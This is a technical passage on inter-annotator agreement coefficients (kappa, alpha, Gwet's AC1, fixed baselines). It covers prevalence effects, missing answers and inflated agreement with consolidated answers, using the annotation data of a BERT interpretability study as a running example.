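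In a companion article, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting specific agreement on positive and negative answers alongside kappa, rather than in place of it, so that readers can see where a low value comes from.

Krippendorff denies that there is a paradox. In his view, reliability data must show that annotators can tell different things apart, and data that hardly vary can't show this. Two thermometers stuck at 20 degrees agree perfectly but don't measure the temperature. Likewise, if all annotators say yes to every cluster, we can't tell whether they judged each one carefully or answered out of habit. Krippendorff has therefore proposed companion measures of how much information the data carry about reliability, comparable to the power of a statistical test. On this view, the remedy for Table C is to collect more clusters that might deserve a "no", rather than to use a different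 coefficient.

Artstein and Poesio defend chance correction because it makes studies comparable. If 95% of items belong to one category, two annotators who answer at random in those proportions agree on 90.5% of them, so observed agreement of 90% is below chance. Raw agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two annotators who choose at random agree on half of the items when there are two equally likely categories and on a third when there are three.

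The communication researcher Xinshu Zhao attacks the idea of chance behind the formula. Kappa's formula can be rewritten as

P_o = P_e + (1 − P_e) × κ

Read literally, the chance correction implies that annotators agree by luck on a share P_e of the clusters and judge only the rest on their merits. For Q1 of the BERT study, that share would be 79%. In *When to use Scott's π or Krippendorff's α, if ever?*, Zhao (2011) argues that these coefficients are appropriate only if coders first set quotas for their answers and then rate by chance as much as they can. Since people rarely behave like this, he concludes that researchers should rarely use them. Zhao, Liu and Deng extended the analysis to 22 indices, 18 of which correct for chance, in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*.

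Krippendorff replied that most of the paradoxes in that analysis come from misleading language. The two sides also disagree about task difficulty. Zhao and his colleagues think that people guess more when a task is hard, so a chance term should depend on difficulty. According to *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply from Zhao's side, Krippendorff denies that coding difficulty has any bearing on whether researchers can rely on the data.

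Zhao's objection applies if the chance term is read literally, as a claim that annotators guessed. But kappa doesn't require that reading, because the term can serve as a reference point even if nobody guessed. Whether it is a useful one depends on what a researcher wants to know.

Suppose two annotators each judge 90% of clusters correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so P_o is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 at any prevalence. Menzner and Leidner simulated such annotators, and the figures below follow from the same assumptions.

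| Clusters that really are meaningful | P_o | Fleiss' kappa | "No" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 10% |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 31% |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.07 | 92% |

Critics of kappa can fairly object that it makes the annotators look worse and worse, although they are equally competent in every row. But their answers do become less useful. When 99% of the clusters are meaningful, almost all the "no" answers are mistakes, because the many meaningful clusters produce far more false rejections than the few meaningless ones produce correct rejections. Kappa measures how well the answers separate one cluster from another in the particular set that the annotators saw. Papers that treat it as a property of the annotators, such as their skill, or of the instructions are misreading it.

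### A fixed baseline

One way to remove the prevalence effect is to ignore prevalence. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed a coefficient called S in 1954, which sets chance agreement at one over the number of categories. For two categories it is identical to PABAK, the "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa" that Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced in 1993. The chance term is then always 0.5, so the coefficient is

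(P_o − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2P_o − 1

It equals 0.733 for Tables A, B and C. For yes-or-no answers, it is raw agreement on a different scale, so it puts any set of studies in the same order as P_o, and a reader can calculate either one from the other.

Defenders of the fixed-baseline coefficient argue that an even distribution is the best assumption when nobody knows in advance how the answers will be distributed. Artstein and Poesio answer that researchers can estimate the distribution from the data afterwards. They also repeat Scott's 1955 objection that adding categories annotators never use raises the coefficient. For Q1 of the BERT study, the coefficient is 0.83 with yes and no as the possible answers. Counting "don't know" as a third answer raises it to 0.88, even if no annotator ever chose it.

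### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a more elaborate alternative, AC1, in 2001. It has the same form as kappa, but its chance term falls as one answer comes to dominate. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) reports that Gwet attributes the kappa paradox to an inadequate formula for expected agreement.

Gwet's model assumes that annotators are certain about some clusters and flip a fair coin for the others. Chance agreement is the probability that two annotators agree and at least one of them flipped a coin. If at least one flipped, they agree half of the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one flipped. The flips can't be observed, so Gwet estimates this probability from the answers. He reasons that an even split between yes and no may be a sign of guessing, and sets the probability to 4p(1 − p), where p is the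 share of yes answers. This is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Chance agreement is therefore 2p(1 − p).

The weak step is estimating how often annotators guess. In Table B, the answers split evenly, so the formula gives a 100% probability that at least one annotator in each pair guessed at random, even though eight of the ten clusters are unanimous. In Table C, the same formula gives a probability of only 25%. The even split in Table B could instead mean that half of the clusters are meaningful.

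To compare the statistics, suppose two annotators each say yes to a random 90% of the clusters without looking at them. Both say yes with probability 0.81 and both say no with probability 0.01, so P_o is 0.82.

| | Random, 90% yes | Table B | Table A | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0 | 0.733 | 0.583 | −0.071 |
| Fixed baseline | 0.64 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
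| Gwet's AC1 | 0.78 | 0.733 | 0.804 | 0.848 |
| Specific agreement on yes | 0.90 | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| Specific agreement on no | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0 |

The random answers have an AC1 of 0.78, which is higher than the 0.733 for Table B, where annotators unanimously judged four clusters meaningful and four meaningless. Among the alternatives to kappa, only specific agreement reveals the problem with the random answers, because it is 0.10 for "no". Menzner and Leidner found the same pattern in simulations with 80% yes answers. Annotators who answered at random had an average kappa of about zero, a fixed-baseline coefficient of 0.36 and an AC1 of 0.53.

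Vach and Gerke (2023) explain these results in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. If two annotators answer independently and each says yes with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). AC1 uses this probability as its chance term, so it compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For yes-or-no answers, the chance terms of AC1 and Fleiss' kappa add up to 1, so when prevalence moves away from 50% and P_o stays the same, kappa falls and AC1 rises.

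In their most striking example, two annotators each say yes to 90% of the items and agree as little as those rates allow. They never say no to the same item, so they disagree on 20% of the items. Cohen's kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76.

Vach and Gerke also reject Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet measured bias against a true value that he defined within the framework from which he had derived AC1, so AC1 came closer to it than kappa did. Vach and Gerke warn against judging AC1 by the verbal scale that researchers use for kappa, and against combining the two coefficients in one meta-analysis. They leave open whether AC1 has a separate use, though they find the comparison it makes counterintuitive. They also think that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems, because any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as on the agreement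 rate.

AC1 has nevertheless become popular. Vach and Gerke counted 3 citations of Gwet's main article in 2010 and 160 in 2021. They attribute part of the growth to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. Gwet was a co-author. James notes that recent language-processing studies with very unbalanced categories report AC1 alongside kappa. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than kappa. That is an advantage in small studies, but a coefficient that always returned 0.8 wouldn't vary at all, so low variation doesn't show that a coefficient measures agreement well.

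In the BERT study, Q2 had better agreement than Q1 by kappa, but Q1 had better agreement by AC1 and with the fixed baseline. Calculated from the published averages, AC1 is about 0.89 for Q1, and about 0.76 for Q2 if Q2 had three possible answers or 0.64 if it had two. A researcher who calculated all the coefficients and then picked one could defend either conclusion, which is why Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results.

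AC1 describes annotators better than kappa does if someone already knows that they are careful. When 99% of the clusters are meaningful, the careful annotators from the previous example, who are right 90% of the time, have an AC1 of 0.78 but a kappa of 0.07. However, they say yes to 89% of the clusters and agree on 82%, almost exactly like the people who say yes to a random 90%. AC1 is therefore high for both groups, and kappa is near zero for both. No coefficient calculated from the answers can establish which kind of annotator produced them, because the two sets of answers are nearly indistinguishable. This is the lack of information that Krippendorff describes.

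### An experiment with known right answers

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tried to settle the dispute by experiment. Over 300 people in 53 cities judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgements were right. They varied the number of categories (two, four, six or eight), the difference in length between the longest and second-longest bars (one to eight pixels), and the balance of the correct answers (50 to 50, 75 to 25, or 99 to 1). They sampled from 9,950 pairs of real judgements to construct 384 rating sessions, each with two raters and 100 items.

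They calculated the true chance agreement in each session from the wrong answers. The bars were designed so that people would guess only between the two longest. Two people who both guess will agree on the right bar a quarter of the time and on the wrong bar equally often. Agreement on a wrong answer must come from guessing, and guessing should produce just as much agreement on right answers, so chance agreement is twice the agreement on wrong answers. They subtracted chance agreement from observed agreement to get what they called true reliability, which averaged 0.555.

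| | Share of variation in true reliability explained | Average error | Average value at 50 to 50 | Average value at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.721 | 0.093 | 0.592 | 0.619 |
| Fixed baseline (S) | 0.691 | 0.096 | 0.560 | 0.561 |
| Scott's pi | 0.312 | 0.327 | 0.370 | 0.040 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.312 | 0.324 | 0.372 | 0.044 |
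| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.312 | 0.323 | 0.374 | 0.045 |

Scott's pi (Fleiss' kappa for two raters), Cohen's kappa and alpha performed almost identically, and worse than all the others. They estimated chance agreement at about 0.57 on average, but the measured value was 0.13. Even for the hardest bars, which differed by one pixel, measured chance agreement was only 0.38. Their estimates were also higher in the easier sessions, where they should have been lower. True reliability barely changed with the balance of answers, but the three coefficients were nearly 90% lower in the most unbalanced sessions than in the balanced ones.

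Raw agreement overestimated true reliability by 13 points on average, and Zhao and colleagues suggest subtracting about 15 points as a rough correction. They recommend trusting raw agreement and AC1 more and being more cautious with kappa and alpha. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites the experiment to argue that the near consensus in favour of chance correction may be ending.

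These are rare data on how people behave, and they make the literal reading of kappa's chance term hard to defend. The experiment is weaker as a test of the coefficients, because the result depends on how true reliability is defined. Vach and Gerke's objection to Gwet's measure of bias applies here too, although they didn't write about this experiment.

A simple model shows how much the definition of reliability matters. Suppose each rater knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses between two bars on the rest. The raters then agree on the wrong bar with probability (1 − k)² / 4, and observed agreement P_o is (1 + k²) / 2. True reliability, as Zhao and colleagues define it, is observed agreement minus twice the agreement on the wrong bar. Here that equals k, the share of items a rater knows. With two categories and balanced answers, kappa is 2P_o − 1, or k². This is lower than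 k for any rater who sometimes guesses, even though nothing is wrong with the correction for chance.

The model fits Zhao and colleagues' data well. They wanted to know how often one rater knows the answer (k), but kappa roughly measures how often two raters both know it (k²). True reliability averaged 0.555 with a standard deviation of 0.248 between sessions, so k² should average 0.555² + 0.248² = 0.37. Kappa averaged 0.370 in the sessions with two categories and balanced answers. More than half of kappa's average shortfall of 31 points therefore appears even in balanced data, where it comes from comparing k² with k.

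The low share of explained variation comes largely from mixing sessions with different prevalence. When two sessions have the same prevalence, the chance term is the same, so kappa ranks them exactly as raw agreement does. In the most unbalanced sessions, 99 of 100 items had the same correct answer, so the raters had almost no opportunity to show that they could tell the two kinds apart. Krippendorff would expect a reliability coefficient to fall in such sessions.

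Zhao and colleagues list other limits: the task was purely visual, each session had only two raters, and the extra categories were nearly empty by design. They also told the raters nothing about how common each answer would be, and the balance varied at random, so the raters had no reason to prefer one answer. By contrast, an annotator who has just seen fifty clusters of team names, surnames and percentages has good reason to expect that the next one will be meaningful too, and may therefore say yes to a doubtful cluster. Several annotators with the same expectation would then agree without having found the same concept. Zhao and colleagues propose a follow-up experiment on such expectations, which would be a closer test of the answers that interpretability researchers collect.

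## When do Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha differ?

On complete data with unordered answers, alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa by (1 − κ)/M, where M is the total number of answers. In most studies this difference is too small to see after rounding. The two can differ noticeably when there are very few answers, some answers are missing, clusters have different numbers of annotators, or some pairs of answers are closer to each other than other pairs.

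### Complete data

Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared the coefficients in 81 simulated settings, running each 1,000 times. The settings combined 50, 100 or 200 items with three, five or ten raters, two, three or five categories, and low, moderate or high agreement. The true values lay between 0.40 and 0.93, and kappa and alpha differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Estimates from a single small sample can differ a little more. With 50 items and three raters, M is 150, so a kappa of 0.40 corresponds to an alpha of 0.404.

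The team did not simulate very uneven categories, but assumed that the coefficients would behave alike there too. This assumption is correct because the formula above holds for any distribution of answers.

They also asked four pathologists to assess 50 breast-cancer biopsies on nine measures. On the eight measures without missing values, kappa and alpha were identical to two decimal places.

The gap is visible in a small pilot. Suppose two annotators judge five clusters, both say yes to three and no to one, and disagree on the fifth. Kappa is 0.52 and alpha is 0.57. If they had agreed on the fifth cluster, both coefficients would be 1, so the small number of clusters matters far more than the choice of coefficient.

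### One "don't know" in Table A

In cluster 9 of Table A, one annotator said yes and two said no. Change the yes to "don't know", and the result depends on what the analyst does with it:

| Treatment of "don't know" | Answers used | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Table A) | 30 | 0.583 | 0.597 |
| Third category | 30 | 0.641 | 0.653 |
| Drop the whole cluster | 27 | 0.706 | 0.717 |
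| Missing, keep the other two answers | 29 | not defined | 0.797 |
| Count as "no" | 30 | 0.814 | 0.820 |

With a third category, observed agreement stays at 0.867, because cluster 9 still has one agreeing pair out of three. The chance term falls from 0.68 to (23² + 6² + 1²)/30² = 0.629, which raises kappa slightly.

If the answer is missing, cluster 9 has only one pair left, and that pair agrees. The only remaining disagreement is on cluster 8, so

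D_o = 2/29 = 0.069

D_e = (2 × 23 × 6)/(29 × 28) = 0.340

α = 1 − 0.069/0.340 = 0.797

A researcher who drops incomplete clusters for kappa but not for alpha would report a kappa of 0.71 and an alpha of 0.80. Almost all of this gap comes from the two "no" answers that only alpha used, rather than from a difference between the coefficients. Kappa can be extended to use these answers if we average the agreement over all clusters with at least two answers and calculate the chance term from all 29 answers. The result is (0.933 − 0.672)/(1 − 0.672) = 0.797, the same as alpha to three decimals.

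### "I was not shown it" and "I cannot judge it"

If an annotator never saw a cluster, analysts should treat the answer as missing. Counting blanks as a category can bring kappa close to zero even when the annotators who judged each cluster agreed. Suppose six annotators share the work, with three judging each cluster, and those three always agree, on yes for half of the clusters and on no for the other half. If blanks count as answers, each cluster has three agreeing pairs of judgements and three agreeing pairs of blanks, out of 15 pairs. Observed agreement is then 0.4, the chance term is 0.375, and kappa is 0.04.

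"I cannot judge this cluster" is different because it is a response to the cluster, so it is better to count it as a third category. If three people independently say it, they have agreed on something that matters to a study of interpretability. Treating the answer as missing would also let annotators raise alpha by avoiding hard cases. For example, if annotator 3 in the modified Table A also answers "don't know" on cluster 8, where the other two said yes, the remaining answers contain no disagreement and alpha rises to 1. With "don't know" as a third category, alpha is 0.66.

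Some evidence seems to count against treating missing ratings as a regular category. In *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) simulated several treatments for Cohen's kappa and found that this one was often heavily biased. They recommend dropping the incomplete items. They measured bias as distance from the kappa that complete data would have given, which assumes that every missing rating has a true yes or no answer. That is reasonable for a cluster that an annotator was not shown, but there may be no such answer for a cluster that an annotator looked at and could not judge.

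Missing ratings can also reveal a fault in the categories. *Comparison studies on agreement coefficients with emphasis on missing data*, de Raadt's dissertation, notes that a rating may be missing because the right category does not exist or because the rater does not fully understand it. Dropping items with these missing ratings would hide the fault.

The BERT study used one opt-out for two situations: annotators had too little information, or the word group was incomprehensible. No single treatment of the opt-out suits both, so the best an analyst can do is calculate the coefficient with and without opt-outs as a category. Giving annotators two separate options would avoid the problem.

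### Answers missing at random

Zapf and colleagues also deleted answers at random from three of their simulated settings, each with 100 items. Alpha used every item that still had at least two answers, and its average was never more than 0.9% from the true value, even with half of the answers gone. For kappa they dropped every incomplete item, with these results:

| Setting | Bias of kappa, 10% deleted | 25% deleted | 50% deleted |
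|---|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, 2 categories, low agreement | −0.8% | −1.4% | −25.9% |
| 5 raters, 5 categories, high agreement | −0.2% | +8.3% | −25.7% |
| 10 raters, 3 categories, medium agreement | −0.3% | −7.8% | −23.7% |

Complete items stay representative under random deletion, but very few remain. If each answer disappears independently and a quarter of the answers are missing, an item with five raters stays complete with probability 0.75⁵, which leaves about 24 items out of 100. When half are missing, about three remain. With ten raters, the expected number is about six when a quarter are missing and 0.1 when half are. The last figure in the table is therefore hard to interpret, since most runs should have had no complete items.

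This also explains why de Raadt and colleagues recommended the method that performed so badly here. Cohen's kappa compares only two raters, so 56% of the items stay complete when a quarter of the answers are missing. With three annotators and 10% of the answers missing, 73% stay complete. In both cases, dropping incomplete clusters wastes data but does little harm if the blanks are random.

In practice, answers may not be missing at random. In the pathology study, 10% of the values for the intensity of progesterone staining were missing, and kappa was 0.74 while alpha was 0.69. The two coefficients differ by about 7%, whereas deleting 10% of the answers in Zapf and colleagues' simulations changed kappa by less than 1%. Zapf and colleagues consider the gap consistent with their simulations, but a more likely explanation is that the pathologists agreed less on the biopsies that one of them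 had left blank, so dropping those biopsies removed some of the hard cases. With only 50 biopsies, the gap could also be due to chance.

In Table A the gap goes in the other direction, because the two remaining annotators agreed on the incomplete cluster. A large gap between kappa and alpha is therefore a useful warning that the incomplete clusters probably differ from the rest. Alpha does not correct for this difference. It is calculated from the answers that exist, so it will be too high if annotators skip the clusters on which they would have disagreed. Zapf and colleagues tested only random deletion, so their results don't cover that case.

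### Different numbers of annotators per cluster

Standard Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of answers for every cluster, while Krippendorff's alpha allows the number to vary. In alpha's coincidence matrix, a cluster with m answers has total weight m, so observed disagreement is an average over clusters, weighted by the number of answers.

Other weights can give quite different results. Suppose half of the clusters have two annotators and 10% of their label pairs disagree, while the other half have five annotators and 30% of their label pairs disagree. The average disagreement is 20% if every cluster counts equally, 24% with alpha's weights, and 28% if every pair counts equally.

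To save money, researchers often use two annotators and add a third only when they disagree. This raises alpha whatever the third annotator answers. If two annotators disagree on 20 of 100 clusters, and yes and no are equally common overall, alpha is 0.60. A third yes-or-no answer on each disputed cluster must match one of the first two, so one pair out of three agrees. If the third annotator says yes to half of these clusters, alpha rises to 0.64. The extended kappa from the Table A example, which weights all clusters equally, would rise from 0.60 to 0.73. The first two annotators are no more consistent, so in this design researchers should calculate agreement from the first two answers only.

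A study can plan for equal numbers of answers per item and fail to get them. In *What is the ground truth?* (Martín-Morató and Mesaros, 2021), 133 students ticked which of ten sounds, such as footsteps or a siren, they heard in 3,930 audio files. The paper reports five annotators per file and at most 131 files per student, but those limits allow an average of at most 4.4 annotators per file (133 × 131 / 3,930). Some files must have had fewer than five, so alpha was the right choice. Its value was 0.696 over all files and sounds.

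Martín-Morató and Mesaros also distinguished two kinds of blank. They recorded a no when a student heard a file but did not tick a sound such as "siren", and a missing answer when the student was never assigned the file. Counting an unticked box as a no assumes that the student considered all ten sounds before moving on, which cannot be confirmed from the unticked box alone.

Alpha rose to 0.745 when they kept only the 64 students whom a statistical model rated most reliable. With 131 files per student, each file then had about two students on average, too few for Fleiss' kappa, which needs a fixed number of answers per file. The model judged reliability by comparing the students' answers with one another, so some rise in agreement was to be expected.

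### Answers that are not equally far apart

Fleiss' kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, so on a ten-point scale, 4 against 5 counts as much as 1 against 10. Alpha can treat disagreements between nearby values as less serious, which can change the result greatly. The pathologists placed the proliferation rate of tumour cells in one of ten ordered levels. Kappa and alpha were both 0.20 when the levels were treated as unordered. When Zapf and colleagues took the order into account, alpha was 0.81, because the pathologists had rarely chosen the same level but had usually chosen similar ones.

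An analyst could also use the same method to place "don't know" halfway between yes and no, at a distance of 0.5 from each. For the modified Table A, the observed disagreement is then 0.1, the expected disagreement is 0.351, and alpha is 0.715. This makes sense if the annotator is torn between yes and no, but not if they lack the information to judge, because a lack of information is not a midpoint. Distances matter even more for concept labels, since two sets of labels can partly overlap.

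A distance has to apply to both observed and expected disagreement. In Lippincott's code for the Python library NLTK, `alpha()` applies it to both, but `pi()`, which calculates Fleiss' kappa, applies it only to observed disagreement and still uses exact matches for the chance term. With "don't know" at the midpoint, `pi()` gives 0.731 for the modified Table A, while applying the distance to both gives 0.705. The error makes kappa higher than alpha on complete data, when it should be lower.

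The instructions in NLTK's code require every annotator to have answered for the same set of items, but `alpha()` still works when answers are missing, because it skips any item with fewer than two answers. A missing answer must have no row in the data, because `alpha()` counts a placeholder such as "NA" as another category.

### Why is alpha below kappa in the BERT study?

For Q2, Dalvi and colleagues report an alpha slightly below kappa for every annotator, which cannot happen with Fleiss' kappa on a single complete table of unordered answers. A full explanation would also have to show why the chance terms are close to 0.50 instead of the 0.63 implied by the final answers.

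One possible cause is that the column headed "Fleiss κ" contains Cohen's kappa, which exceeds alpha whenever the two annotators' percentages of yes answers differ enough. With about 180 clusters and a roughly even split between yes and no, a difference of just over five percentage points is enough.

This explanation can reproduce the published figures. The counts below are a reconstruction, not data from the study, and assume 177 sibling pairs with only yes and no as answers:

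| | Yes answers | Matches with final answer | Cohen's kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 110 | | | |
| Annotator 1 | 94 | 151 | 0.702 | 0.700 |
| Annotator 2 | 91 | 144 | 0.625 | 0.621 |
| Annotator 3 | 80 | 141 | 0.602 | 0.592 |

The match rates are 0.853, 0.814 and 0.797, so the reconstruction agrees with all nine published values to three decimals. It also explains annotator 3's chance term of 0.49, which is possible for Cohen's kappa but not for pooled yes-or-no answers. However, the reconstruction uses eight adjustable numbers to fit nine published ones, so the match is only moderate evidence, and other counts might fit equally well.

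Such a mix-up would be easy to make. In NLTK, the only agreement function whose description mentions Fleiss is `multi_kappa()`, which follows Davies and Fleiss and equals Cohen's kappa for two annotators. The study's third statistic, "average observed agreement", also appears under that name in NLTK's description of `avg_Ao()`. The documentation of GATE, a text-processing toolkit, cites Davies and Fleiss for extending Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. But Dalvi and colleagues don't name their software, so this evidence is circumstantial.

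The reconstruction is also inconsistent with the study's reported total of 142 yes answers among 187 pairs. It requires 110 yes answers among 177 pairs, so even if all ten omitted pairs were yes, the total would be only 120.

A third category for "don't know" would lower the chance term, as the earlier comparison of Q1 and Q2 suggested, but it does not fully solve the problem. With three possible answers, annotator 1's pooled chance term of about 0.507 is possible only if at most about 67% of the pooled answers were yes. If the final answers were 75.9% yes, annotator 1 can have said yes to at most 59% of the pairs, a difference of 17 percentage points. But annotator 1 and the final answers disagreed on only 14.7% of the pairs, and their yes shares cannot differ by more than that. A third category would also leave alpha above Fleiss' kappa.

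Missing answers alone cannot reverse the order. The study compared one annotator at a time with the final answer, so each sibling pair had at most two answers. If one is missing, there is nothing to compare it with, and the pair is excluded from both alpha and kappa. The two coefficients could still differ if the team treated opt-outs as a category for one and as missing for the other.

Cohen's kappa is the simplest explanation for the order of the two columns. The low chance terms also suggest that the agreement figures and the final totals come from different sets of sibling pairs, or from different versions of the answers. The published paper does not settle either point. The coefficients differ by at most 0.01, so the size of the agreement is hardly in doubt, but a reader cannot tell which answers it describes. The raw annotations on the project's dataset page could resolve this if they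 include each annotator's answers.

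## Does agreement with a consolidated answer show that annotators agree?

Agreement with a consolidated answer can overstate how much annotators agree with each other, because each annotator helped to produce that answer. If two annotators disagree on 20 clusters and the consolidated answers side with each of them on ten, each annotator will differ from the consolidated answers on only ten of those clusters.

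The BERT study's kappas of 0.61 and 0.64 come from comparisons with a consolidated answer, although Dalvi and colleagues present them in the main text as inter-annotator agreement.

### A majority vote on Table A

If the consolidated answer for each cluster in Table A is the majority's, clusters 1 to 8 count as meaningful and clusters 9 and 10 don't. Annotator 1 differs from the majority on cluster 9, annotator 3 differs on cluster 8, and annotator 2 never does.

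| | Annotators with each other | Annotators with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.583 | 0.780 |

The 0.780 is the mean of the three annotators' kappas (0.608, 1 and 0.733). The BERT study averages in the same way. Using a chance term of 0.68 throughout gives a kappa of 0.79.

On cluster 8, annotator 3 disagrees with both of the others, so two of the three pairs disagree. But only one of the three annotators disagrees with the majority. The same thing happens on cluster 9, so comparing annotators with the majority instead of with each other halves the measured disagreement.

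Annotators can score fairly well on this measure just by guessing. If three annotators flip a coin for every cluster, all three agree on a quarter of the clusters, and two of the three match the majority on the rest. Each annotator therefore agrees with the majority 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75% of the time. Their kappa with the majority is 0.5, although their kappa with each other is 0.

Carletta had already objected to this kind of comparison in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), the article that argued for kappa in dialogue research. With two possible answers, at least half of the annotators always match the majority, so agreement can't fall below 50%, or below 67% if there are three annotators. Carletta also objected that the method treats the majority as an "expert" that is always right.

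### How much higher can the figure be?

There is a limit to the inflation, whatever method produced the consolidated answer. Let d(a, b) be 1 if the answers a and b differ and 0 if they match, and let c be the consolidated answer. If a and b differ, c can't match both of them, so

d(a, b) ≤ d(a, c) + d(b, c)

With n annotators there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each annotator belongs to n − 1 of them. Adding up the inequality over all pairs therefore counts each annotator's disagreement with c exactly n − 1 times:

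average disagreement between annotators ≤ (n − 1) × Σ d(a, c) / [n(n − 1)/2] = 2 × average disagreement with c

This is true for every cluster, however many possible answers there are, so it is also true for the average over clusters.

For yes-or-no answers and a majority vote, the exact ratio is easy to calculate. If m of the n annotators dissent from the majority, the share of disagreeing pairs is 2m(n − m) / [n(n − 1)] and the share of dissenters is m/n. The first divided by the second is

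2(n − m) / (n − 1)

When one annotator dissents, the disagreement between annotators is twice the disagreement with the majority. This is always the case with three annotators, because at most one of them can dissent from a majority. The ratio can be lower in larger groups, such as 1.33 when seven annotators split four to three.

If the chance term stays the same, doubling the disagreement doubles kappa's distance from 1, so

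κ between annotators ≥ 2 × (κ with the consolidated answer) − 1

For Table A, 2 × 0.792 − 1 gives 0.583, the kappa between the annotators.

### The BERT figures

Applying the bound to the BERT study requires assuming that all three annotators answered every item. The lowest values in this table follow from the published averages and, for kappa, from unchanged chance terms:

| | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|
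| Reported agreement with the consolidated answer | 0.917 | 0.821 |
| Lowest possible agreement between annotators | 0.834 | 0.642 |
| Reported kappa | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Lowest kappa between annotators | 0.22 | 0.29 |

These values are only lower limits on the agreement between annotators, because Dalvi and colleagues don't explain who made the final decisions or how. The true agreement equals the lower limit if a majority vote settled the yes-or-no answers, and is higher if the consolidators sometimes sided with a lone dissenter.

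Agreement between annotators also has an upper limit, provided that every consolidated answer was one that at least one annotator had given. If the annotators split two to one on a cluster, two of the three pairs disagree, and either one or two annotators differ from the final answer. If all three gave different answers, all three pairs disagree, and two annotators differ from the final answer. The annotators therefore can't have agreed with each other more often than with the final answer, so their agreement with each other was between 0.834 and 0.917 for Q1 and between 0.642 and 0.821 for Q2.

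Under the same condition, each disputed item adds one or two mismatches to the study's table. The three annotators' mismatch rates add up to 0.249 for Q1 and 0.536 for Q2. The table therefore shows only that the annotators disputed between 12% and 25% of the clusters in Q1 and between 27% and 54% of the sibling pairs in Q2.

That condition can fail. In *Content analysis of Persian/Farsi Tweets during COVID-19 pandemic in Iran using NLP* (2020), two annotators had a kappa of 0.47 and discussed the tweets they disagreed on. In a few cases they settled on a label that neither had chosen. When this happens, both annotators differ from the final answer, so their agreement with it can be lower than their agreement with each other.

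The assumption that every annotator answered for every cluster is also doubtful, because several published match rates don't correspond to a whole number of clusters. If only one annotator answered for a cluster, the final answer probably repeated theirs. That would add a guaranteed match to the table without adding a pair of annotators to compare, so the real agreement between annotators could be lower than the limits above.

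Still, the published figures give some evidence that the annotators weren't guessing. If three people each said yes to a random 88% of the clusters, the majority would say yes to 96% of them, and each person's kappa with the majority would be only 0.28. In the study, 87.1% of the final answers to Q1 were yes and kappa was 0.61. The consolidators also can't have adopted one annotator's original answers throughout, because that annotator would then have matched the final answers every time.

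### What other projects compared

In *Intention-based Segmentation* (1993), Passonneau and Litman asked seven people to divide stories into parts by marking where the speaker had finished one communicative task and started another. Agreement with the majority averaged 89% over 20 transcripts. By the ratios above, agreement between the participants was between 78% and 85%.

For a short excerpt with 11 possible boundaries, the article reports how many people marked each one, so agreement with the majority can be compared exactly with agreement between pairs. Participants agreed with the majority in 71 of 77 decisions, or 92%. Pairs of participants agreed in 197 of 231 comparisons, or 85%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.59.

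Passonneau and Litman also found that agreement with the majority was 91% where the majority saw no boundary and 73% where it saw one. A majority of seven people is at least four, so the second figure could not have been lower than 57%.

*Linear Segmentation and Segment Significance*, a later paper on the same kind of task, reports that judges agreed with the majority 62.4% of the time and that their average kappa with each other was 0.331. These two figures can't both describe all the yes-or-no decisions. If the 62.4% did, judges would disagree with each other more than 37.6% of the time, but a kappa of 0.331 allows at most about 33% disagreement. The 62.4% probably leaves out places where nobody marked a boundary, which shows that such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

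The closest precedent for the BERT table comes from the same institute. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, had professional annotators mark passages that used any of 18 propaganda techniques. Two annotators first worked through the same articles separately, then met with a consolidator to discuss every marked passage and agree on a final version. A second team did the same with other articles. The study measured agreement with gamma, a chance-corrected coefficient for passages that may only partly overlap:

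| | Annotators with each other | Each annotator with the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 and 0.74 |
| Team 2 | 0.34 | 0.76 and 0.42 |

Da San Martino and colleagues write that the values became much higher after the discussions. But the higher values measure the annotators' agreement with a final version they had helped to write, so they don't show that the annotators would agree more with each other on a new article. Of the passages that only one annotator had marked, 53% remained in the final version. Each of these was a disagreement between the two annotators but a match between one of them and the final version.

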